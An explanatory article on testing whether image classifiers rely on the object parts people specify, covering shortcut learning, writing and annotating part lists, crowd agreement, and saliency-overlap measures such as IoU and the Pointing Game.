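# Testing whether image classifiers rely on the parts people say they should

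## What a concept requirement is and why accuracy does not test it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "lobster", "shark" or "tench" (a freshwater fish). Most classifiers today are neural networks, and developers judge them chiefly by accuracy, the share of test photographs they label correctly. Accuracy does not measure how the classifier arrived at a label. It may label a lobster correctly because of the claws, or because of the plate under the animal. To tell these cases apart, researchers ask people which visible parts should identify each class, then check whether the classifier's correct predictions depend on those parts.

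### Right answers from the wrong cue

The input to a classifier is a grid of numbers that encode the colours of the pixels. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones, and ends with one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Each score is a linear function (in effect a weighted sum) of the features in the second-to-last layer, as *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) points out. During training, an algorithm goes through many labelled photographs and adjusts the network's weights so that the right class scores higher. Nothing in this procedure requires the network to use claws, and it can use any pattern of pixels that goes together with the label.

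Photographs often contain such patterns. Anglers pose with their catch, so many training pictures of tench show a person holding the fish. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (2021) found that human faces were highly relevant to the "tench" predictions of ResNet-101, a widely used network. An earlier study had found the same reliance on person-related features in a network with a different architecture, which suggests that the problem comes from the data rather than the architecture. Nawar (2023), in *A System for Model Diagnosis centered around Human Computation*, deliberately created the lobster case by training on photographs of lobsters on restaurant plates. *UNBOX* (2026) reports a classifier that responds more to the vegetation behind a daisy than to the flower's form.

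Hands, plates and vegetation are shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the data but do not belong to the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word more broadly, for any decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. That definition includes rules based on the object's own surface texture. The narrower sense is more useful when the question is about parts.

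Researchers only partly understand why training would favour the plate over the claw. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a proof that, in a simplified mathematical model of training, a network learns spurious features faster than features of the object in the early stages. Speed may not be the only reason. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) cites theoretical work according to which standard training fits a cue like the background even when that cue predicts the label less completely than the object does.

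### Why a high score does not settle it

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes appeared elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned their positions. At least three rules would have earned the same high score on the first test: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. Testing on more pictures of the same kind would not show which rule the network uses, because all three give the same answers on them.

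Ordinary test sets share this defect. Developers usually split one collection of photographs at random into a training set and a test set, so if hands appear in most of the training photographs of tench, they also appear in most of the test photographs of tench.

High average accuracy can conceal much lower accuracy on some groups of images. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report results for ordinary training on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the category of bird correlates with a land or water background. Average accuracy was 96.8%, but accuracy in the worst group (the combination of bird and background with the lowest score) was 75.8%. On UrbanCars, where both the scene and a second object correlate with the type of car, average accuracy was 94.7% and worst-group accuracy was 47.7%.

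Tests on unusual photographs, which Geirhos and colleagues argue for, help but don't show which parts of an object a classifier uses. A classifier that correctly labels a cow on a beach does not need grass, but it may still go by the texture of the hide and ignore the head, legs and outline. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. To find out whether a classifier uses claws, someone has to test for claws specifically.

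### The requirement

A concept requirement makes that expectation checkable by stating which concepts a classifier should use to recognise a class, as in "orange claw → lobster". A concept is any visual property that people can name. It may be a semantic part (a piece of the object that people can point to, such as a claw, fin or eye), a part with a colour or shape, or something in the background. Nawar calls such rules "mechanisms" and also has longer ones, such as "red body, red head, red leg → lobster". A requirement applies to a photograph only if all the concepts to the left of the arrow are visible, and the classifier meets it only if it uses all of them. The requirements for one class make up its part list.

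People base a requirement on what they know about an object, such as a lobster, without regard to any model. A classifier can therefore be accurate and still violate the requirement in every photograph. Such a violation may or may not be a fault. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and a part list is one way for people to specify the solution they intend.

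### Presence, representation and dependence

"The classifier recognises lobsters by their claws" means that the classifier depends on the claws to recognise lobsters. This claim is easy to confuse with two weaker ones, and much of the apparent evidence for it supports only those.

One claim is that the claws are visible in the photograph. This is a fact about the image, so a person can check it without running the model. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept in this way, as an intrinsic property of an example, unrelated to any prediction.

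The other is that the model represents the claws, meaning that its internal numbers carry information about whether claws are present. A researcher can test this by training a small second program, called a probe, to detect claws from the numbers in one layer. If the probe succeeds, the information reached that layer, though it may not pass beyond it.

Dependence means that the prediction rests on the claws. Wang and Lu define it through a comparison of two images, the original x and a copy from which someone has removed the cue q while leaving the rest of the scene as it was:

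Δ = (score of the predicted class on x) − (score of the same class on x without q)

If Δ is positive, the classifier relies on the cue. The predicted label may not change, because a cue can add a lot to the score of a class that would have scored highest without it.

In practice, classifiers sometimes represent a feature without depending on it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) audits ten skin-cancer classifiers for an image artifact called "microscope". The artifact drops out over the last few layers of a clean classifier, but in one affected by the shortcut it keeps a large share of the measured importance through to the final score. At the final score, that share ranged from about 0% to 43% across the ten classifiers. Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026), in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, isolated the visual patterns behind a shortcut in one model and looked for them in a second model whose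 training data lacked the shortcut. The second model still had the patterns, which were distinct and appeared in coherent places. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites earlier tests in which clinical models often encoded a patient's age or sex, though this did not always drive unfair predictions.

The location where a model represents a cue can also mislead. Wang and Lu ran images through a network with and without a cue, then copied the internal values at the cue's location from the run without the cue into the run with it. In early layers, this reproduced most of the effect of removing the cue. Past a certain depth, typically around 60% of the way through the network, it no longer did, although the prediction still depended on the cue. Any method that reads late layers location by location has to account for this.

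### Necessary parts, sufficient parts and alternatives

A part is necessary for a prediction if the classifier does not make the prediction without it. A part is sufficient if the classifier makes the prediction from that part alone. Claws are neither necessary nor sufficient for an image to show a lobster, since a lobster's claws may be out of frame and crabs have claws too. This is one reason people add colours to parts or combine several parts in one requirement.

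Feng and colleagues measure necessity and sufficiency in a model as frequencies. The necessity of stripes for "zebra" is how often stripes are present when the model predicts "zebra". Their sufficiency is how often the model predicts "zebra" when stripes are present. Both figures are easy to compute, since they need only concept labels and predictions. But because they measure only how often the concept and the prediction occur together, neither establishes that the prediction depends on the concept. A classifier that recognizes lobsters entirely by the plates they are served on will still get a high figure for the necessity of claws if the lobsters on those plates have claws.

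A stricter test changes the image. To measure sufficiency, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tests trained models on pictures that contain only the object, on a background of average colour, and on pictures that contain only the shortcut, such as a coloured patch. If a model still names the class from the patch alone, the patch is sufficient. To measure necessity, the part is removed instead. If claws and antennae are each sufficient, removing the claws does not change the label, even in a model that uses the claws whenever they are present. A drop in the model's score for the class can reveal that it uses the claws even when the label stays the same.

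Hidden parts raise a similar problem for the requirements themselves. A lobster's claws may be covered by garnish or cropped out of the photograph, and a list that required claws would then penalize a classifier for ignoring something that is not in the picture. A part list may therefore offer alternatives, such as "claw → lobster" and "antenna → lobster". The classifier must use every concept within a requirement, but satisfying one requirement on the list may be enough. Nawar has a lenient rule of this kind, under which an unmet requirement counts against the model only if people rated it the most typical of those that apply to the photograph. If the model satisfies a different one, the rule supports no conclusion about the rest.

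### Counting

In a hypothetical example, a classifier correctly labels 100 photographs of lobsters, and the requirement is "claw → lobster". Claws are visible in 80 of the photographs. In 48 of those 80, a test finds claws in the learned evidence, meaning the concepts the model used for its prediction.

The satisfaction rate is the percentage of applicable photographs in which the model uses the required concepts. Here the requirement applies to the 80 photographs that show claws, and the model uses the claws in 48 of them, so the rate is 60%. The other 32 are counterexamples, in which the claws are plainly visible but, according to the test, the model did not use them. The remaining 20 photographs show no claws, so they cannot be tested against this requirement, and counting them as failures would lower the rate to a meaningless 48%. The model's accuracy on the hundred photographs is 100%,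 and it would be the same if the model had used claws in all 80 or in none.

Now suppose that in 12 of the 32 counterexamples the model used the antennae, and that the list contains "antenna → lobster" as an alternative. A lenient count that drops those 12 leaves 20 counterexamples and raises the rate from 60% to 48 out of 68, about 71%. The model has not changed, so a satisfaction rate means little without the counting rule behind it. The rate is also subject to sampling error. With 80 testable photographs, a 95% interval around 60% runs from roughly 49% to 71%.

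These definitions limit the test in two ways. A photograph still counts among the 48 if the model used both the claws and the plate, so a report of the rate should also include whatever else the model used. Nawar also restricts the hundred photographs to correct predictions and leaves wrong ones, which might be just as revealing, to later work.

### What can count as evidence

The example depends on what a test finds. Many tests start from a saliency map, which estimates how much each region of a photograph contributed to the prediction and is usually shown as bright areas laid over the picture. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) warns that such maps may fail basic sanity checks or change when the image is altered slightly.

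Studies of part use draw on five kinds of evidence. Some measure how far the bright areas of a heatmap overlap with the parts that people have marked. Others have people describe the bright areas, as in *Salient ImageNet* (2021), where paid workers judged whether a highlighted pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Part-intervention studies cover, remove or swap a part and record the change in the prediction. A fourth group tests whether rules about parts hold in the network's internal representations. The fifth audits classifiers trained with part labels to check whether the final class follows from the parts the model reports. Training on the labels does not guarantee this. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) caution that such a model's output may rest on other features of the image.

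## How annotators write the part lists and mark the parts

To test whether a classifier uses a lobster's claws, people must first list claws as a part of the lobster and then record which photographs show them. Crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, or a few trained annotators usually do both jobs. Their mistakes affect the satisfaction rate and are hard to tell apart from faults in the classifier.

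### Writing requirements for one photograph

In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) had workers write requirements one photograph at a time. The researchers were studying mistakes that models make with high confidence when recognizing indoor scenes. One model, for example, labelled a kitchen as a conference room because of a chair and the ceiling. To describe that mistake fully, the researchers also needed to know what the model should have used, which in this photograph was the microwave, oven, counter and sink. They called finding this out the "Should-Know" task.

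Workers do not start from a blank page. A program first drafts a scene graph, which is a list of the objects in the photograph and the relations between them. Relations help with rooms because a sink next to an oven suggests a kitchen, while a sink next to a mirror suggests a bathroom. Each worker then does the following:

1. marks the proposed objects and relations as correct or wrong;
2. rates how relevant each one is to recognising the scene, on a slider from 1 (not relevant at all) to 20 (highly relevant);
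3. adds anything the program missed, by typing its name and drawing a box around it;
4. ticks the smallest set of concepts that is enough to identify the scene.

Step 1 is necessary because the program scores only 33% on classifying objects and 59% on relations. The researchers accepted such a poor draft because judging a suggestion takes less effort than thinking of one, and because workers who choose from the same suggestions end up using the same words. However, suggestions can steer people, so a worker who sees "counter" on the screen may tick it and never think of the extractor hood.

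The requirement comes from step 4. If a worker ticks the microwave and the oven, the requirement for that photograph is "microwave, oven → kitchen". The slider could not replace this step, because a highly relevant concept can still be redundant. For example, a fridge may add nothing once the oven is on the list.

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues collected answers for 300 photographs from each of two image collections. They grouped similar photographs and gave workers only the most central one from each group. They paid 300 workers $1.15 each. Workers needed approval rates above 90% and could do only one task in the whole experiment. The researchers also checked a random sample of the answers by hand.

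### Writing requirements for a whole class

Nawar collects requirements for each class rather than for each photograph. To write a requirement, a worker enters a set of concepts, such as "grey fin, grey shark head → shark", and gives the set a typicality rating between 0 and 1. The instructions encourage workers to propose several sets. If two workers enter the same set, the system averages their ratings, and if one worker enters it twice, the system keeps the first entry. The developer who ordered the test decides how many requirements a class needs before collection stops. In one of Nawar's sessions, the lobster list began with 22 requirements and the shark list with 14.

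Colour is the only attribute workers can attach to a part. They can write "grey fin" but not "triangular fin". This restriction matters for sharks, because dolphins also have grey fins.

Class lists also depend on what people remember. For his simulations, Nawar assumed that an expert supplies 60% of the relevant requirements and a lay worker 40%. If lay workers forgot things independently of one another, three of them would together miss about 22% of the list (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). People probably forget many of the same things, so the three would miss more than that.

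### Two meanings of typicality

Nawar introduces typicality as the likelihood that a combination of concepts appears in an image of the class. When he interprets his results, however, he treats a high value as high certainty that the image shows the class. For a set of concepts C and a class y, these are two different probabilities:

- appearance: P(C | y), the share of images of y that show C;
- certainty: P(y | C), the share of images showing C that belong to y.

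Adding a concept to a set can never raise its appearance value, because every photograph that shows a grey fin and a grey head also shows a grey fin. It will often raise the set's certainty, though. Suppose that 80 of 100 lobster photographs show a claw, and 20 of those also show antennae and a tail fan. The appearance value is 0.80 for the claw alone and 0.20 for all three parts. But many photographs with claws show crabs, while almost any photograph with all three parts shows a lobster, so the longer set has the higher certainty.

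The ratings in Nawar's data fit the certainty reading. One of the highest-rated shark requirements is "grey fin, grey shark body, grey shark head", and one of the lowest is "shark body", which presumably appears in most photographs of sharks. Certainty is also the more useful meaning, because a part list should specify what identifies a class. But a worker who read the question the other way would rate "shark body" close to 1, and the average of that rating and a colleague's low one would have no clear meaning. The rating form should therefore define the scale.

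Requirements with high typicality tend to be long, so they apply to few photographs. For example, "red body, red head, red leg → lobster" matched none of Nawar's photographs. Shorter requirements apply to more photographs, but a classifier that meets them may still be unable to tell the class from similar classes.

### What each kind of list lets a test ask

Workers write each Should-Know requirement for a specific photograph, so its concepts are visible there, and a test can immediately check whether the model used them. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues record each omission as a triple of the true class, the missing concept and the wrong prediction, such as "kitchen, no oven, conference room". They can then look for other images with the same failure. The task does not directly provide a satisfaction rate for "oven → kitchen", because workers looking at different kitchens tick different sets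 of concepts. Someone would first have to merge these sets into a common list.

Each requirement in a class list covers many photographs, so researchers can compute a rate. When several alternatives apply to the same photograph, researchers can rank them by typicality, as lenient counting rules require. But the list doesn't record which photographs show the parts, and people who write for a whole class are likely to have ordinary specimens in mind. In *From Recognition to Understanding*, Sharifi Noorian (2025) developed a separate tool, Perspective, that people use to find and describe atypical images.

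### Marking the parts

In Nawar's system, a worker first answers whether a concept appears in an image and, if so, draws one box around it. If there are several instances, the instructions are to box the leftmost or topmost one. This keeps boxes comparable across workers, but it leaves a lobster's second claw unmarked, so a program that relied on the boxes would treat that claw as background.

These answers are image-level annotation, meaning labels for what is visible in each photograph. Class-level annotation gives one set of labels to the whole class. Because lobsters have claws, for example, every lobster photograph gets the label "claw". This takes much less work. In CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird photographs, annotators judged 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as the colour of the wing or the shape of the bill. Labelling all 11,788 photographs takes nearly 3.7 million labels, while labelling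 the 200 species takes 62,400. But class-level labels are wrong for any photograph where the part is out of sight, so an audit based on them can reach wrong conclusions.

Developers of concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then compute the class from them, often use a majority vote to turn CUB's labels for individual photographs into labels for whole species. If most photographs of a species show a black tail, every photograph of that species gets the label "black tail", including one where a branch covers the tail. This removes annotators' random errors, but it also removes the record of what each photograph shows.

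### Three datasets with parts already marked

Researchers who can't afford new annotations often use an existing dataset. Three common ones have image-level marks but differ in which parts they cover and what form the marks take.

| Dataset | Photographs | Parts | Form of the mark | Claws and eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 11,788, of 200 bird species | 15 body parts | One point per visible part | Eyes, but no claws |
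| PartImageNet | About 24,000, in 158 classes | 2 to 5 per kind of object | Pixel mask | Neither |
| RIVAL10 | About 26,000, in 10 classes | 18 attributes, including parts such as wings | Pixel mask | Coloured eyes, but no claws |

CUB has the most detailed part list. Its 15 parts are the back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, nape, tail and throat, plus the left and right eye, leg and wing. Researchers can therefore test a requirement about a bird's eye, but to test one about its claws they would have to use the leg instead.

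PartImageNet covers more kinds of objects in less detail. Its parts for a fish are the head, body, fin and tail, and its parts for a four-legged animal are the head, body, foot and tail. Annotators mark the eye as part of the head and the claw as part of the foot. The existing marks are enough to test "fin → shark", but testing "eye → shark" would require marking the eyes separately. None of the three datasets includes lobsters.

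RIVAL10 has broad classes such as bird, dog, car and ship. Its attributes include both parts (beak, horns, wheels) and properties of the whole object (metallic, hairy). The same attribute can occur in several classes, so researchers can use the dataset to test, for example, whether a classifier treats wings on a bird and wings on a plane alike. The classes are too broad to test how a classifier tells two species of woodpecker apart.

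The form of the mark also limits later tests. A point shows where the beak is but not how far it extends, so a researcher who wants to cover the beak has to guess its outline. A box gives an extent, but often an inaccurate one. A lobster's antenna is long, thin and usually diagonal, so when the lobster is on a plate, the box around the antenna contains mostly plate. A classifier that used the plate could then appear to use the antenna. A pixel mask avoids this problem but takes much longer to draw.

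Few datasets have such masks. In *Fine-Grained Image-Text Correspondence with Cost Aggregation for Open-Vocabulary Part Segmentation*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that part labels are scarce compared with labels for whole objects. They add that differences in part granularity make it harder to move a program from one dataset to another. For example, "head" in PartImageNet includes the eyes and mouth, so a satisfaction rate for it does not correspond to any single part in CUB.

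### Whole body or belly

Differences in granularity also cause problems within a single project. One annotator writes "yellow body → goldfinch", and another marks "yellow belly" in a photograph where leaves cover most of the bird. Both are right, but a program that compares the strings finds no match.

Nawar's solution is to list parts at two levels. At the class level, the list for a kitchen contains the oven, sink and fridge. At the lower level, each of these has its own list, and the fridge's list contains a door and a handle. His system has no third level, although a handle also has parts. He advises developers to begin with the class level, because running both levels together can create an unexpectedly large number of tasks.

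For whole objects, software can do some of this work. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-labelled the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, the collection researchers most often use to compare image classifiers. When one class was a subtype of another, annotators chose the most specific label and software added the broader one, so a photograph labelled "agaric" was also labelled "mushroom". Software could add broader labels in the same way to record which parts are visible, since a photograph that shows a belly shows some of the body. This would not work for recording the parts a classifier uses, because a classifier that uses the belly does not necessarily use the body as a whole. The comparison therefore has to keep the finer label.

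### Hidden and tiny parts

Annotators can know that an object has a part without seeing it in the photograph. If a lobster is photographed from above with its legs hidden under its body, a careful annotator may still answer yes to "leg". CUB's annotators could mark a part as not visible, which at least separates whether the bird has the part from whether the photograph shows it.

It is harder to write a rule for very small parts. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object. The annotators zoomed in and found minivans and socks that covered a few dozen pixels and were recognisable only from the surrounding scene, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team then asked only for objects that a viewer notices immediately. An equivalent rule for parts would exclude the eye of a distant shark. This would make the marks more consistent, but a classifier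 may respond to details that people overlook, and researchers could not detect that from the marks.

Other questions only came up during the work, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face. Volkov and colleagues kept such objects and flagged them as renditions or reflections, so that later users could decide for themselves whether to count them. Anyone writing a part list for lobsters would have to make a similar decision about the claw of a cartoon lobster on a menu.

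### Class names that misdescribe the photographs

A list writer who is given only a class name may describe the wrong thing. Volkov and colleagues found that the ImageNet class "tiger cat" contains striped tabby cats, oncillas (small wild cats from Central and South America) and tigers. "Ear, spike, capitulum" nominally refers to spikes of grain, but most of its photographs show corn. Someone who went by the name might write "bristles → ear", a requirement that would apply to almost none of the photographs. The class would then have few testable images, and researchers could easily conclude, wrongly, that its parts are often hidden.

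To prevent this, the annotators had to study the photographs before labelling them. They compared the images with reference works, noted the features that distinguish the class (for a snake, head shape, body pattern or scale texture) and wrote a definition in a shared table. If the class name was misleading, they preferred to change the name and keep the photographs. This procedure is close to writing a part list, and using it would improve one. The team acknowledges the risk that an error in a shared definition spreads to every photograph of the class.

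A photograph can be labelled wrongly even if the class name is fine. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the original validation labels incorrect, and found no object from any ImageNet class in 3.8% of the photographs. One snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper was a sidewinder, a nearly identical American species. Tests limited to correct predictions can still include such cases, because a classifier that repeats the wrong label counts as correct. Nawar took his fish and lobster photographs from ImageNet, but he chose them by hand for their backgrounds, so their error rate may differ from the average.

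### Disagreement and the cost of resolving it

Volkov and colleagues had expected good guidelines and trained annotators to be enough. They gave their seven annotators feedback throughout, and occasionally gave several of them the same images without telling them. Comparing the answers exposed careless work and situations that the guidelines did not cover, and the team revised the guidelines repeatedly during labelling. Some disagreement therefore comes from unclear questions, and collecting more votes on the same question will not remove it.

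Crowdsourcing projects nevertheless tend to rely on votes. Nawar measures agreement on a presence question as

agreement = max(yes answers, no answers) / all answers

and the system keeps sending the question to new workers until agreement reaches a threshold set by the developer. A cap of 250 workers per question prevents it from running forever.

To see how many workers this takes, Nawar simulated them. Each simulated worker answered a question correctly with a fixed probability, either 0.7 or 0.8. He varied the minimum number of workers (3, 5, 7 or 9) and the threshold (0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9), and applied the threshold only to the presence question. The number of workers rose with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, with workers who were right 80% of the time, every question reached the cap of 250.

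The formula explains the direction of this result. As more workers with 80% accuracy answer, the majority's share settles near 0.8, and chance becomes less likely to push it up to a threshold of 0.9. It is odd, however, that no question finished early, because three independent workers of this accuracy all give the same answer 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), and unanimity satisfies any threshold. The uniform result may therefore be partly due to how the simulator handles questions, so 250 is not a reliable forecast of what a real crowd would cost.

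A threshold of 0.6, at the lenient end, accepts every result when three workers answer yes or no, because the majority is always at least two thirds. If the workers are 80% accurate, about 10% of the accepted answers are wrong, and at 70% accuracy about 22% are.

Nawar lists the agreement measure among the limitations of his system, and it can require more answers than necessary. Suppose 16 workers say a claw is visible and 4 say it is not. Agreement is 0.8, so more answers are needed to reach a threshold of 0.9. But if each worker is independently right 80% of the time and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the claw are already 4¹² to 1, or about 17 million to 1. A rule that stopped when the odds were high enough would need far fewer answers than one that requires near-unanimity.

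That calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. If most people mistake a shark's pectoral fin for its dorsal fin, the majority vote will be wrong even with a thousand annotators. Volkov and colleagues note that majority voting reduces random errors but leaves shared biases in place. They cite earlier work on bird photographs in which a single expert label was better than the average of ten crowd labels. For a list that distinguishes the nape from the crown, a few birdwatchers are probably better than a large crowd.

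### Lists written by language models

Writing the lists by hand is slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model do it. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts text and images. They asked it for concepts that combine a part with an attribute and help to predict the class. For birds, it produced entries such as "black beak" and "rounded head". Unlike Nawar's form, which allows only colours, such a list can include shapes and patterns.

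The format resembles a part list, but Jeon and colleagues wanted concepts that their own model could use to compute the class, so a concept was useful if it helped predict the label. Many such concepts would also make good requirements, but a shortcut such as the water behind a shark would not. Restricting the model to parts and their attributes excludes most backgrounds, but it does not show whether people would accept each remaining entry or how typical they would find it.

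GPT-4o also judged which concepts were present in each photograph. The researchers themselves then marked points and boxes on a sample of images to show where the parts were. They marked only the part, so for "barred red tail" they marked the tail. These marks can show that a model relied on the wrong area of the image, but not whether the tail in the photograph is barred or red.

Machines are less reliable at marking parts than at naming them. Choi and colleagues found that CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a text matches an image, responds more weakly to the names of parts than to the name of the whole object. Earlier programs for outlining parts made errors no person would make, such as placing a bird's beak at the tip of its tail. Choi and colleagues improved considerably on those programs, but a person still needs to check any program's mask before it is used as the standard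 for judging another model.

The ImageNet project suggests how annotators and models might divide the work. In an earlier case study on difficult images, the same team showed annotators the labels on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them. The annotators accepted the model's answer about half the time and otherwise kept their own. In the final round of checking, a language model proposes labels, a second program draws the boxes, and annotators accept or reject each one with the class definition in view. Volkov and colleagues concluded that this combination was better than either people or models alone, but warned that the proposals may influence annotators. Their evidence concerns whole objects, and parts may be harder.

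If a model writes the part list, a person would have to check whether each entry belongs to the object and distinguishes the class from similar ones. They would also have to check whether the model correctly marked parts as present or absent in a random sample of images. Where possible, annotators should write a few entries of their own before they see the model's list, because someone who has just read "black beak" is less likely to notice that the feet are missing.

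## Measuring the overlap between a model's explanation and the marked parts

Once annotators have marked the claws in a photograph, a researcher can compute a saliency map for the classifier's prediction and measure how much of the map's bright area falls on the claws. This takes no further human work, so it can cover thousands of photographs. But it is hard to infer from this overlap that the prediction depends on the claws.

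### From a heatmap to a number

The procedure has four steps:

1. compute a saliency map for the class that the model predicted;
2. keep only the pixels above a threshold, which form the salient region S;
3. compare S with the part mask G, the set of pixels that annotators marked as the part;
4. average the result over all photographs that show the part.

Methods for step 1 differ in what they compute. The plain gradient measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the class score. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, whose output is a coarse grid of features, and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. LIME divides the photograph into patches, hides random sets of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the score from which patches remain visible.

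Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, defined three measures for step 3. Their name for the second is "ground truth coverage", which for a part mask amounts to part coverage:

- intersection over union (IoU) = |S ∩ G| / |S ∪ G|
- part coverage = |S ∩ G| / |G|
- saliency coverage = |S ∩ G| / |S|

Suppose the claw mask G has 400 pixels, the salient region S has 1,000, and they share 300. Their union has 400 + 1,000 − 300 = 1,100 pixels, so the IoU is 300/1,100, or about 0.27. Part coverage is 300/400 = 0.75, so the salient region covers most of the claw. Saliency coverage is 300/1,000 = 0.30, so 70% of the salient region lies outside the claw.

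Turning such numbers into a satisfaction rate requires choosing a measure and a cut-off. This photograph satisfies "claw → lobster" if the rule is "part coverage of at least 0.5", but is a counterexample if the rule is "IoU of at least 0.5".

The 700 bright pixels outside the claw could lie on the antennae or on the plate, and saliency coverage for the claw alone is the same in either case. To look for shortcuts, it makes more sense to let G be all the parts on the part list together, because saliency coverage then drops only when bright pixels fall outside all of them.

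Some studies also use the Pointing Game, which checks whether the map's brightest pixel falls inside G. It needs no threshold, but it ignores the rest of the map.

### Why small parts score low

Suppose a lobster's eye has 40 pixels and S again has 1,000. Even if S contains the whole eye, the IoU and the saliency coverage are only 40/1,000 = 0.04, while the part coverage is 1. A low IoU for eyes may therefore mean only that eyes are small.

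Grad-CAM usually computes its map from a network's last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, this layer is a 7-by-7 grid for a standard photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers about 1,000 pixels. A map this coarse cannot outline an eye, even if the model depends heavily on it.

It helps to compare each part's coverage with chance. If the photograph has 10,000 pixels and S has 1,000, a randomly placed S would cover 10% of any part on average, whatever the part's size. The claw's coverage of 0.75 is 7.5 times that, and the eye's coverage of 1 is 10 times. The eye therefore ranks above the claw relative to chance, although the claw's IoU is much higher (0.27 against 0.04). Neither measure proves that the classifier relies on a part, but the ratio to chance isn't higher just because a part is large.

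### Sorting photographs by pattern

Boggust and colleagues wanted to replace the habit of looking through a few heatmaps and picking out striking ones. They combined their measures into eight patterns, four of which concern correct predictions. Their examples come from ImageNet, where G was a box around the whole object:

- high IoU: nearly every pixel in the box around a trailer truck mattered to the prediction;
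- high saliency coverage with low part coverage: the bright area was a tractor's tyre;
- high part coverage with low saliency coverage: the bright area included a streetcar and the tracks;
- low IoU: the bright area for "snowmobile" was a helmet.

A box around a whole tractor marks the tyre only as some region of the object. Part masks would also label that region as a tyre, which someone could look up on the list for "tractor".

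The researchers also spent half an hour with a dermatologist reviewing a skin-cancer classifier's predictions, sorted in this way. The annotators' masks outlined the lesions. In one group of photographs, the classifier had responded to image artifacts that occurred only with benign lesions. The dermatologist could excuse a few such cases but said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many there were.

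In another group of cases, by contrast, the bright area included the skin around the lesion, which lowers saliency coverage. The dermatologist found these cases interesting because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible border. A low score can therefore come from a mask that leaves out legitimate evidence.

### One score for a whole model

In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024) averaged IoU and Pointing Game results over entire datasets to give each model a single score. They first tested this by planting a shortcut in images of handwritten digits. They added a small coloured square to the corner of each image, and in one version the colour revealed the digit. A model trained on that version reached 99.6% accuracy, which fell to 46.1% when the researchers randomised the colours. The brightest pixel in its explanation was on the digit in 4.8% of images and on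 the square in 93.7%. For a model trained with random colours, the brightest pixel was on the digit in 69.9% of images.

A second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, and models that classify whether a person is smiling. The researchers selected the training photographs so that black hair went with smiling and blond hair with not smiling. The resulting model was 93.6% accurate on test photographs with a similar bias, but the brightest pixel in its explanations never fell on the mouth.

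Their most relevant result for part lists came from three models that they trained in the same way on balanced photographs. Accuracy was nearly identical, but the maps differed:

| Model | Accuracy | Brightest pixel on mouth | On nose | On eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 2.4% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 1.3% |

If the only requirement were "mouth → smiling", model A would mostly meet it and model B almost never would. Bang and colleagues suggest that where people may wear masks, a developer might prefer a model that doesn't rely on the mouth. They also caution against concluding much from the eyes' low scores, which are probably due to the eyes' small size. The skin, which surrounds and includes the other features, contained the brightest pixel more than 99% of the time for all three models.

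These maps came from Grad-CAM, which uses a coarse grid. The nose and mouth are close together, so a peak on the mouth could appear on the nose if it falls one cell too high. The models very probably do differ, since the same method produced all three sets of maps, but it is much less certain that model B judges smiles by the nose.

Bang and colleagues then scored 195 ImageNet classifiers against boxes around whole objects. The average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which they could apply to 150 of the models. A cut-off that suits one method therefore can't be used for the other. Transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and exchange information among all of them, scored lower than convolutional networks, which build up features from neighbouring pixels. The researchers attribute this to the blocky maps that plain gradients produce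 for transformers, and they advise against comparing scores across the two types.

IoU and the Pointing Game ranked models similarly (rank correlation 0.90). Some accurate models had low overlap, and some inaccurate models had high overlap. Bang and colleagues offer one possible reason why an inaccurate model can have high overlap: it may focus on an apple but use only its colour, because every apple in training was red. No overlap measure can detect this, since the red and the apple occupy the same pixels.

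### Ranking named parts against each other

Overlap with one mask requires a threshold. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, avoid it by comparing parts within the same photograph. A segmentation program outlines up to twelve named parts, such as eyes, ears and tail. For each one the researchers add up the saliency inside the outline and divide by its area:

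mean saliency of a part = total saliency inside the part / number of pixels in the part

They rank the parts within each photograph and average the ranks over many photographs. The result is a Segment Attribution Table.

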